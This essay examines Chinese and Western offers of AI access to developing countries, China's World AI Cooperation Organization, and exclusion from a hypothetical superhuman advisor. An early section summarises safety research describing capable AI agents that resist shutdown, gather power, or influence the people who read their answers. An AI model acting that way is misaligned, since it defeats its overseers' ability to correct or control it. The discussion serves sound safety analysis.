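# Rival offers of AI access to developing countries, China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and exclusion from a superhuman advisor

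## The question and the kinds of AI access at stake

Companies in China and a few high-income countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and most other states use whatever those companies sell or give away. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) calls this technological dependency, meaning that a country relies on foreign AI for growth and public services but has little influence over how it develops. China now competes with the United States and its allies to offer developing countries models, computing power, training and a voice in rule-making. One product of that competition is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body in Shanghai that had 38 founding members by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

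The competition also bears on an argument about a hypothetical Western-controlled AI that gives better advice than any human expert. According to this argument, shutting developing countries out of the advisor would make it less legitimate and less safe, and would push those countries into a competing consortium (a group of states, with or without companies, that jointly controls an AI system and decides who may use it). Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "shutting out" means, since a supplier can grant or refuse at least six separate kinds of access.

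### The superhuman advisor

A superhuman advisor is a hypothetical AI that answers questions better than any human expert in nearly every field but does not act on its own. The older name for it is an oracle. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his definition of an oracle as an AI "that does nothing but answer questions". A pocket calculator is already an oracle, but only for arithmetic. Bostrom distinguishes the oracle from the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which acts on goals of its own.

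The case for an AI that only answers questions rests mostly on safety. An agentic system observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on the range of actions open to the system, how strongly it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They worry that a capable enough agent would tend to resist shutdown and gather power, more or less whatever its designers told it to do, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources. Nobody yet knows how to specify goals that reliably prevent this.

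A designer can respond by limiting the AI's actions or its goals. Limiting its actions means confining a system that may well have goals so that it can only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling such a system and found considerable challenges even with this restriction. One is that the system can still affect the world through the people who read its answers.

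Bengio and colleagues focus on the AI's goals instead. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, later described how the system would have to be trained. For a statement y in a context x, the system returns Q(y | x), an estimate of Pₙ(y | x). Pₙ(y | x) is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner with given prior beliefs would assign to y after seeing n pieces of evidence.

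The training has two unusual features:

- The data separate "someone claimed this" from "this is so". The aim is for the system to treat the wishes in human writing as facts about humans, without taking them over as its own.
- No training signal depends on what happens in the world after an answer goes out, so training has no direct reason to favour answers that steer people.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, such training would rarely produce a dangerous system. But the proof concerns a specification, and the step that separates claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm.

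All of this concerns a machine that has aims of its own. Its owner could also misuse it deliberately, which the 2026 proof leaves out of scope. Armstrong concedes in *Risks and mitigation strategies* that owners might use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a user can easily turn a pure advisor into something like an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, following the advice, reporting what happened and asking again. A government with a competent civil service could run that loop by hand.

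Someone must also decide which questions the advisor will answer. In the 2026 design, a guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds (ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p) and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold, α. Suppose the harm has a 1% chance without the answer and a 2% chance with it. The difference in log-odds is about 0.70, so the guardrail withholds the answer if α is 0.5 and allows it if α is 1. Whoever chooses α and the list of harms sets the terms for every user, including users in countries that had no part in the choice. *AI Safety* (2026) would add independent verification and operational controls around the system, and outsiders would have reason to want a say in those too.

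### What the answers would be worth

What the advisor would do for its holder, and what its absence would cost everyone else, varies a lot by use.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over how to split a trade deal worth 100, and one would secretly accept anything above 30. A counterpart who has to guess might offer 45 to be safe, while one with a good estimate from an advisor could offer 32. The numbers are invented, but the direction seems right. The government with the advisor gains those 13 points at the other's expense, so the state without one ends up worse off than if nobody had one. Military planning looks similar, with higher stakes. Bengio and colleagues list military purposes and the design of new weapons among the ways people could abuse a non-agentic system.

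Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, observe that few people would gain much from using an AI drug-discovery tool directly, and that someone could easily repurpose one to find toxins. A restricted group could run the tool while everyone gets the medicines. A country without access to the tool might then be much better off than before, although it would still depend on others to look for treatments for the diseases its own population has.

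Nobody can measure any of this, because the advisor does not exist. An accurate forecast may also be of little use to a ministry without the staff or money to act on it. If so, part of the gap between those who have the advisor and those who don't would come from inequalities that existed before it.

### The suppliers and the developing countries

Each side of the competition includes several actors. On the Western side, the US government and US companies have different interests, and most US allies have no frontier model of their own, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. US allies without such a company are customers for frontier AI, as developing countries are.

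China's partners are just as varied. WAICO's founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that a Brazilian minister was among the founders' representatives at the signing. These states are not necessarily China's allies, since a state can sign China's treaty and still buy American models. Foreign-policy scholars use the term "hedging" for taking offers from rival sides at once to avoid depending on either.

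Dennis and colleagues define developing countries by the World Bank's line for low- and middle-income economies, a gross national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. China fell just under that line, so an income test alone would count the main rival supplier among the countries it supplies. It makes sense to exclude China and keep the rest, which is roughly the group that Xi Jinping, China's president, calls the Global South.

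Countries can also be divided by their access to chips. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, borrows a distinction between a "Compute North", which has priority access to advanced AI chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South", which has to rent. This division need not match the one by income, since a middle-income state can host a large data centre and a small rich state may have none.

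### Six kinds of access

Seger and colleagues found that people who call for "democratising AI" may mean wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits, or a say in governance, and that these goals sometimes conflict. Dennis and colleagues sort the channels into resources, access to systems, and money. A state deciding how far to rely on a supplier needs a slightly finer list, because the things on offer differ in who can take them back. The speeds below are rough judgements.

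| Kind of access | What the state holds | Who can withdraw it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Answers from a model on someone else's machines | The seller or the seller's government | Hours, or a contract's notice period |
| Weights | A copy of the model's trained parameters | Nobody, for the copy in hand; the developer can keep back the next version | Never, though the copy ages |
| Computing power | Rented time, or chips of its own | The host, for rented time; chip-exporting states, for replacements | Days if rented, years if owned |
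| Training | People who can build or run AI | The funder, for future places only | The next intake |
| Share of gains | Money | The paying company or state | The next payment date |
| Vote | A say over a system's rules | The other members, by changing the rules or going around them | Months or years by procedure, sooner if strong members ignore the body |

Letting people use an AI model costs little, and ordinary markets already spread this kind of access. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can reach ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But this access can also be lost quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American company received an export-control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, and announced the same day that it was disabling both for every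 customer. Anthropic did this even though it objected to the order, so good relations with the company would not have protected a buyer.

By contrast, a supplier that releases a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Seger and colleagues list several options between full secrecy and full release, such as hosted models, programming interfaces, and downloads with some parts missing. Such restrictions can fail, as when Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and they leaked onto a public file-sharing network a week later. For that reason, a supplier who fears misuse of a superhuman advisor would probably not release its weights. A developing country can more realistically count on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, but which falls further behind with each new release elsewhere.

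A country that has a model's weights still needs machines to run them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated that a handful of countries could decide which others receive computing power. A state that rents machines loses access if the host locks its account, while a state that owns its chips can run them until they fail but then needs an exporter's permission to replace them. Building a substitute for the model itself is even harder, since training a single large language model costs $300–400 million, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). The remedies proposed in that paper include portable workloads, meaning software that a user can move from one host to another. If a health ministry can switch hosts in a week, the first host has much less leverage when it threatens to cut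 off access.

The benefits of training last longer than access to rented hardware because the provider cannot take back what people have learned. Training is part of what diplomats call capacity building, the training, equipment and advice that let a country use or make AI itself. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Xi announced 5,000 AI training and seminar places for developing countries. China could still cancel unfilled places, and a richer country could hire the graduates away.

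A share of the gains may come as aid, as tax revenue, or under an arrangement like the Windfall Clause. Seger and colleagues describe the clause as a voluntary commitment that becomes binding once a company adopts it. The company must then donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a substantial fraction of world output, for example 1%. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so at 1% the state would have only a promise of money until a single company's annual profit exceeded $1 trillion, which is far more than any company earns now.

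A vote provides none of the other kinds of access directly, but it could affect all of them. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance the principal role, since it is where people settle the conflicts between wider use, development and profit. KBC reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". It matters which body the seat is in, because a vote in WAICO gives Laos no say over a model that an American company runs in Virginia. To have a say over the advisor itself, a state would need a seat in whatever body controls it, such as the "Frontier AI Collaborative" that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests as a channel for legitimate access.

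A supplier that can withdraw access to AI can also threaten to do so, and the threat can work without being carried out. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the five main problems with benefit sharing, because a powerful state could use shared AI to pressure a weaker one into adopting policies against its own interests. A government might therefore rationally prefer a worse model that it holds outright to a better one that the supplier can take away.

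### When a state counts as excluded

A state is excluded from a system when it has neither dependable use of the system nor a vote on its rules. Promises of future use or a future vote don't change this, because the system's holder can withdraw them. Three hypothetical states show where this definition is hard to apply.

State A buys use of the advisor at list price, under a contract that the seller can cancel. It has no vote, so its position depends on whether that use is "dependable". If the chance of a cut-off is 1% in any year, A has about a 90% chance of ten unbroken years (0.99¹⁰). At 5% a year the figure falls to 60%, and at 20% to 11%. That scale has no natural point where use stops being dependable. These figures also assume a constant yearly risk, which probably makes A's position look better than it is, because a cut-off is most likely during a quarrel with the seller's government,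 when A would most want advice.

State B runs an older open-weight model on its own machines. Its access to that model is about as dependable as its electricity, but it can't use the advisor and has no vote over it, so the definition counts B as excluded. How much exclusion hurts B depends on the task and on the gap between the two systems. The older model may identify a crop disease nearly as well as the advisor, but in trade talks with a delegation that has the advisor, even a small gap could still leave B with a bad deal. B's model is part of its outside option, the best arrangement a state can get if it stays out of a given consortium or the consortium turns it away.

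State C has a vote but no computing power. Under the definition, C is not excluded, which seems too generous if it never gets an answer from the system. Its lack of computing power matters less than one might expect, since it could consult an advisor running on someone else's computers. Securing the right to ask is harder, because one vote among 38 probably cannot do it unless enough other members want the same thing.

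Exclusion is a matter of degree for all three countries. A can drift towards exclusion without anyone deciding to exclude it if its relations with the seller's government worsen. C can move towards inclusion by finding allies. Suppliers can also reduce exclusion without ending it. For example, they could lengthen the notice period in A's contract from a day to two years, which would give A time to arrange an alternative.

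The argument about the advisor then raises two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether exclusion would lead these states to create a rival consortium, or strengthen an existing one, beyond what they would have done anyway. B might join to get a better model, while A might keep its contract and hedge. The second is how a rival consortium would affect safety and the advisor's legitimacy (its right to give authoritative advice, or people's belief that it has that right). Even if a rival appears, its effect is not obvious. Two builders in a race might both cut corners on safety, but a second advisor might also be the only independent check on what the first one tells its owners.

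## What China offers developing countries

China's government has described its offer to developing countries in a series of documents since October 2023. Nearly all of them state aims, and the few promises that an outsider could check are mostly about training courses. The part of the offer that a ministry can use today is open-weight models from Chinese companies, and none of the documents requires those companies to keep releasing them.

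### The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 resolution

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) is a short statement of principles that Xi put forward in October 2023. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms. It also calls on countries that supply AI products to respect the recipient's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Initiative supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and a bigger voice for developing countries in rule-making.

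Some of this also serves China. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but US limits on sales of advanced chips to China are the obvious target. In July 2026 Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a complaint that Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) described as longstanding. A developing country that endorses these principles also takes China's side in a dispute over China's supply of technology.

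China then took the subject to the UN, where it sponsored the resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. China's foreign minister counted 143 co-sponsors, about three quarters of the UN's members, in his speech *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024).

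The resolution requires very little of countries. It encourages developed countries, and "those developing countries in a position to do so", to train people, share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to set a price or refuse. It does not cover military AI, and it mentions the risks of open models alongside their benefits. The only task with a deadline is a report that the Secretary-General must write for the Assembly's eightieth session, "within existing resources". Countries could support the resolution without committing to spend anything, so the 143 co-sponsors are better evidence of demand for AI than of confidence in China as the supplier.

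Wang announced China's own contribution that September, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It has five goals and ten actions, which include joint laboratories, AI infrastructure, models for health care and agriculture, and data in more languages. Nine of the ten actions are things that China or its government "is ready to" do. Only one includes a number, stating that the government will hold 10 AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China's (2025) submission to a UN commission on science and technology includes the plan in English and Chinese. In the Chinese version, the government commits to ten more workshops and seminars in addition to a first workshop that China had already held.

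### The 2025 Action Plan

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) followed on 26 July 2025. It has thirteen points, and four of them bear most directly on developing countries:

- Point 4 calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, a common standard for computing power, and help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".
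- Point 5 is about open source. It proposes open-source communities that cross borders, shared technical documentation, and "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources".
- Point 11 makes the UN the main channel for digital governance and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.
- Point 12 encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries through joint infrastructure and laboratories, training, shared datasets, events that match buyers with suppliers, and platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments.

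None of the Action Plan's thirteen points includes a sum of money, a deadline or a quantity, so a developing country's finance ministry could not include any of it in next year's budget. A document addressed to every government can hardly set their budgets, however, and specific programmes could still follow. The plan is also vaguer than its 2024 predecessor about who should act. The earlier plan listed actions that China would take or was ready to take, whereas most sentences in the 2025 plan begin "we need to", and point 12 addresses leading countries in general.

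Point 5 of the plan uses the word "non-sensitive" without defining it or naming anyone to decide what counts as sensitive. China could therefore release its everyday models, keep back the most capable one and still be acting as the plan recommends. A superhuman advisor would presumably be among the most sensitive technologies, so China could withhold it on those grounds.

On the day the Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed the body that became WAICO, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Two months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which proposes five campaigns to apply AI to public services, science, industry, culture and education, again without giving quantities.

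MLex's *Chinese premier calls for global AI cooperation, pledges digital fund* (2025) reported that Li, at the UN the same month, promised a fund within five years for a "Digital South" initiative. The article gave no amount. UN News (2025) reported that a separate China-UN facility for cooperation among developing countries would start with $10 million. That facility is for development in general. Even if all of its money went to AI, it would pay for about 3% of the $300–400 million that *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* gives as the cost of training one large language model.

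### What Xi pledged in July 2026

The pledges became more specific a year later. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, made three promises for the next five years. China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, develop "AI application cooperation centers" with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Fortune (2026) reported the same promises.

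If 125 countries shared the 5,000 places equally, each would get eight a year for five years. That could help a small state a good deal if the eight people spent a year learning to run a data centre, but hardly at all if they attended a week of lectures. Xi's terms "opportunity" and "seminar program" cover both.

The six groupings are the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries. Together they cover most of the developing world, with some overlap (Egypt belongs to three). The speech doesn't include the centres' sites, budgets, opening dates or planned work. Their name suggests they would apply existing AI to local problems, which is much cheaper than building models.

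China's planning commission and other departments published another plan on the same day. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists some of its eight areas, including better access to computing power, more open-source development and the training of digital talent. Computing power would be the most valuable of these for a country short of computing hardware. China Daily's summary gives no amount, and Xi's three promises don't include computing power.

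### Evidence of delivery

The ten workshops are the best test of China's record because they are its oldest promise with a number and a deadline. Wang said China and the UN Secretariat held the first in Shanghai within two months of the 2024 resolution, with nearly 40 countries taking part. Zhao's *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (2025) reports that the second, in Beijing in May 2025, had 37 representatives from 35 developing countries. The third, in October 2025, brought officials and experts from 20 countries to Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) quotes Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official, who called three workshops in some fifteen months "remarkably fast".

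Saleh is right that this is quick for diplomacy. But the first of the three he counts came before China promised another ten, so China had held two of the ten in this series with about ten weeks left. It may still have kept its word, because the promise covered "workshops and seminars" and several Chinese ministries run courses under other names. A later official count doesn't show whether it did. China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) reported in May that the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a set of UN members that China and Zambia co-chair, had held four open meetings and three workshops in two years, with nearly 200 representatives taking part. The group also plans regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

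What people learn on these courses is harder to establish. The October 2025 workshop lasted six days and included visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, plus cultural activities. Such a programme lets officials meet Chinese suppliers and each other, but it won't teach anyone to maintain a cluster of AI chips. A two-week course in April 2026 had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. China would need about 240 courses of that size to fill 5,000 places, or nearly one a week for five years. That is feasible for a government of China's size, but much faster than the pace of the workshops.

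Most of this evidence comes from the hosts or Chinese state media, and the praise comes from guests those outlets chose to quote. The attendance figures are probably accurate, but they don't show whether a participant's ministry did anything differently afterwards.

The record on MAZU is better because China has delivered a system that people can use. China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'* reported that representatives of Djibouti and Mongolia received access in July 2025, and that the urban version was on trial in 35 countries and regions across Asia, Africa and Oceania by January 2026. China delivered customised versions to Jordan and Sri Lanka in April 2026, according to *Upgraded MAZU to enhance forecasting* (Zhao, 2026). Djibouti received an upgrade at the July 2026 conference, and it should enter service by the end of the year, according to Shanghai Municipal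 Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026).

If 35 countries and regions already had MAZU on trial, Xi's promise to let 30 countries use it probably meant something more than a trial, such as a customised system in daily service. Otherwise, he promised less than China had already done. Only a handful of countries had a system like that by mid-2026. China's weather agency also planned to train 2,000 people over three years and to offer 100 scholarships and 50 posts for visiting scholars. If Xi's 5,000 includes those 2,000, which is unclear, he promised much less new training.

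MAZU is cloud-based, so a country that uses it may depend on machines that someone else runs. Losing access would hurt that country most during a cyclone season. But cutting off access would do China a lot of damage for very little gain, and the risk of a cut-off is surely lower than with a system that gives its user an advantage over China in trade talks.

### Why the open-weight models matter more

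A government that wants AI this year can download a Chinese model instead of waiting for a centre or a training place. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model. A university in Nairobi could retrain R1 on Swahili medical records and sell the result to clinics without asking or telling DeepSeek.

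When a tax office sends questions to a model on a foreign company's servers, the company receives them, and its government may be able to demand them. If the office runs the model on its own servers and configures the network properly, no data goes abroad. An order like the one that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 would also not affect a copy that the office already holds. People who study misuse worry that such copies cannot be withdrawn, because someone could remove the model's safeguards.

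The price advantage is real, but only the download is free, and running the model is expensive. As an invented example, suppose a server costs a ministry $150,000 a year, including power, staff and depreciation, while a commercial host charges $1 per million tokens (the word fragments by which sellers bill). The ministry would have to process 150 billion tokens a year before its own server became cheaper. Most small ministries would fall well short of any similar threshold and should rent access from a host.

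Developing countries still benefit from open weights when they rent access to a model. Any company with suitable machines can host the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If one host raises its price or closes an account, the customer can switch to another host and keep using the same model. A customer of a closed model would have to switch to a different model, which may answer differently and need new testing.

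### How far behind the frontier they are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models, including those made outside China, were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. That estimate may not hold for medicine or law.

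A report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which China Daily quoted in May 2026, goes further, describing the performance gap between leading Chinese and American systems as "effectively closed". This is compatible with a lag of several months, because a model can be half a year behind and score only a few points lower on a test. A country's leading systems may also include closed ones that ministries cannot download.

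How much a lag matters depends on how fast the frontier moves. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every D months. A model L months behind can then complete tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the frontier model can. The table applies this formula to the two estimates and to a much longer lag.

| Lag (L) | If the frontier doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
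|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 79% |
| 7 months | 30% | 67% |
| 16 months | 6% | 40% |

So a model four months behind the leading one could work alone for only half as long, or for almost as long. Even half would be enough for many public services, since a system that sorts benefit claims doesn't need to work alone for a day. But a government competing with another is at a disadvantage if its model is the one that lags, as the earlier trade-talks example showed.

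The models that developing countries actually run are probably further behind than these estimates suggest. The estimates are for the strongest open models, which need more memory than a district hospital, for example, can afford. The memory for a model's weights, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits stored per parameter, divided by eight. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at eight bits each its weights alone take up about 671 gigabytes, which fills nine chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Storing each parameter in four bits halves the memory and reduces the number of chips to five, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A model with 7 billion parameters needs only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits and will run on a decent laptop, but it is much weaker.

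### Who uses them

China's own figures on use are large but hard to interpret. Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the UN meeting in May 2026 that China's open-source AI communities had developed more than 170,000 multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) and supported over 20 million developers worldwide. China Daily did not report how either number was calculated. The model count could include thousands of slightly altered copies of a few originals, and a "developer" might be anyone who once opened an account.

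Neither figure separates China, where a large share of those developers presumably live, from Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia. Regional use of open-weight models is also hard to measure. Download counts include automated repeat downloads and may place a user in Accra in Virginia if they rent a server there. Traffic to a company's chatbot excludes everyone who runs the weights locally or buys access to the model from another host. Surveys can reach some of those people, but many users of an app don't know which model it uses. All three methods would probably undercount local copies run on local machines, the use that matters most for independence, because the model's developer has no record of it.

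### Chips and profits

Computing power is the scarcest input. At the same UN meeting, Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the divide between developed and developing economies. Zambia chairs the Group of Friends with China, so he was unlikely to be criticizing China. Open weights don't directly close the gap in computing power. They may even make it more obvious to a government that has a model but can't run it.

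China is in a poor position to fill the gap with hardware. The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated in a few countries, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described, and US curbs restrict what China can buy. While chips are scarce in China, a Chinese company that installs them in Africa can't use them to train its next model at home. Model weights can be copied at almost no cost, so China can share them freely even while chips are scarce. This probably explains much of why China's offer emphasizes software and courses but is vague about computing power. The offer could change if China's own chip production grew quickly.

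The supply of weights may not last either. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues that giving weights away leaves their makers without profit, because the competition between hosts that benefits customers also hurts developers. A developer has to recover the cost of training, while a rival host can download the weights and pay only to run them. If training cost $350 million and competition left the developer a margin of 10 cents per million tokens, it would have to sell 3,500 trillion tokens to break even before a newer model took its customers.

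Companies have ways around this. A developer with a cloud business, such as Alibaba, can use a free model to attract cloud customers. Others can release a good model and charge for a better one, or find investors who are willing to wait. The Chinese state could also subsidize releases to gain influence abroad. So the releases may continue, but García Herrero's argument does show that they depend on a business plan or a subsidy that the recipients can't see and have no say in.

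If the releases did stop, a developing country would keep every model it already had and fall behind gradually. After a year, a four-month lag would become sixteen months. On the table's faster assumption, the country's best model would go from completing tasks half as long as the frontier model can to tasks about a sixteenth as long. A year is enough time to look for another supplier, and is more notice than Anthropic's customers got in June 2026.

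## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models have no say in whether Chinese companies keep releasing them. WAICO is the only part of China's offer that gives countries a vote, but members vote on the organisation's own programmes, budget and membership. WAICO has no AI model for them to control.

### From proposal to signature

Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025. An early article, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, used the abbreviation WACO and described an offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. CGTN (2026) reported that China's government was speeding up work on the organization in June 2026. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign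 Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Eight more countries signed about two weeks later. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists Dominica, which signed on 30 July, and seven others that signed the next day. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Vietnam had the diplomat temporarily running its embassy sign, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The difference in rank might reflect how keen each government was, or only who was available that day.

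SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists these 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The table keeps SESEC's regional groups, which put Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
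| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

On 9 November, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, put the total at 38 without naming the newcomer, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

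SESEC cites a Chinese research centre's estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks too high, because the members' populations add up to closer to 40% of the world total. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that, so the other 36 have less than a quarter of the world's people. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not members, and neither is any EU country, although two members, Serbia and Georgia, have applied to join the EU.

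### Whether the agreement is in force

A government that signs a treaty of this kind usually shows only that it intends to join. It becomes bound later, when it ratifies or accepts the treaty. The phrase "founding members" obscures this difference, since most of the 38 had only signed when Guo used it.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, writes in an analysis of the agreement's main articles that Article 15 brings it into force after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the official text in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

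Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a resolution accepting the agreement, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (18 November). The resolution instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary (the government that keeps the original treaty and records who has joined). Acceptance is generally equivalent to ratification, so Russia probably counts as the second state once its notice reaches Beijing.

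It is less clear whether a third country has ratified the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* first gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but later gives it as the date the Russian resolution does. The second version is much more plausible, because a Russian resolution can take effect without any other country ratifying anything. No third ratification is publicly known, but one could have happened, since the foreign press rarely notices when a small state's parliament approves a treaty. Only China's record as depositary would settle the question.

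A meeting in Beijing in November was more likely a preparatory meeting of signatories than the organisation's first summit, which is what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls it. Iran's speakers there were an official from the vice-presidency for science and another from the foreign ministry, who are rather junior for a summit. If only two states had completed ratification, the meeting can't have been a session of WAICO's Council either, because the Council does not exist until the agreement is in force. Guo's remarks on 9 November are also consistent with a preparatory meeting, since he described China's ratification as part of the work of setting the organisation up.

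### What the agreement covers

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes, in Magliveras's account. They are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to widen cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- running a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
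- cooperating on capacity building;
- aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
- cooperating on science and technology, and encouraging joint work on open-source AI;
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's process;
- working with other international organisations.

The matching platform is the most concrete of these. Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays. It could post the request, and a hospital group in Malaysia or a company in Hangzhou could answer. The ministry and the supplier would then have to agree on a price, a contract and where to run the software. The platform would save some time for a ministry that doesn't know who sells what, but the ministry would still have to find the money to pay for the software.

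Magliveras reports no shared model or computing power for members, and no duty to test a dangerous system, disclose an accident or hold back a release. Safety is among the organization's purposes, but the functions closest to it are aligning governance rules and sharing good practice, and members can decide how much of either to do. Magliveras skips Articles 4, 8, 11 to 14 and 16, but he is a lawyer who complains that the UN has produced no binding AI rules, so he is unlikely to have left out a binding safety duty if he had found one.

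At the Beijing meeting, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, the Iranian foreign ministry official, called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to AI models, computing power and infrastructure, Tehran Times reported. A member would have less reason to ask for this if the agreement already provided it. Ghaebi also wanted action against military AI, which Article 3 puts outside WAICO's work. The line between civilian and military use will be hard to apply to general-purpose systems. A superhuman advisor could help an agriculture ministry plan irrigation and a general staff plan a blockade, and the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, has no test for whether such a system falls within its scope.

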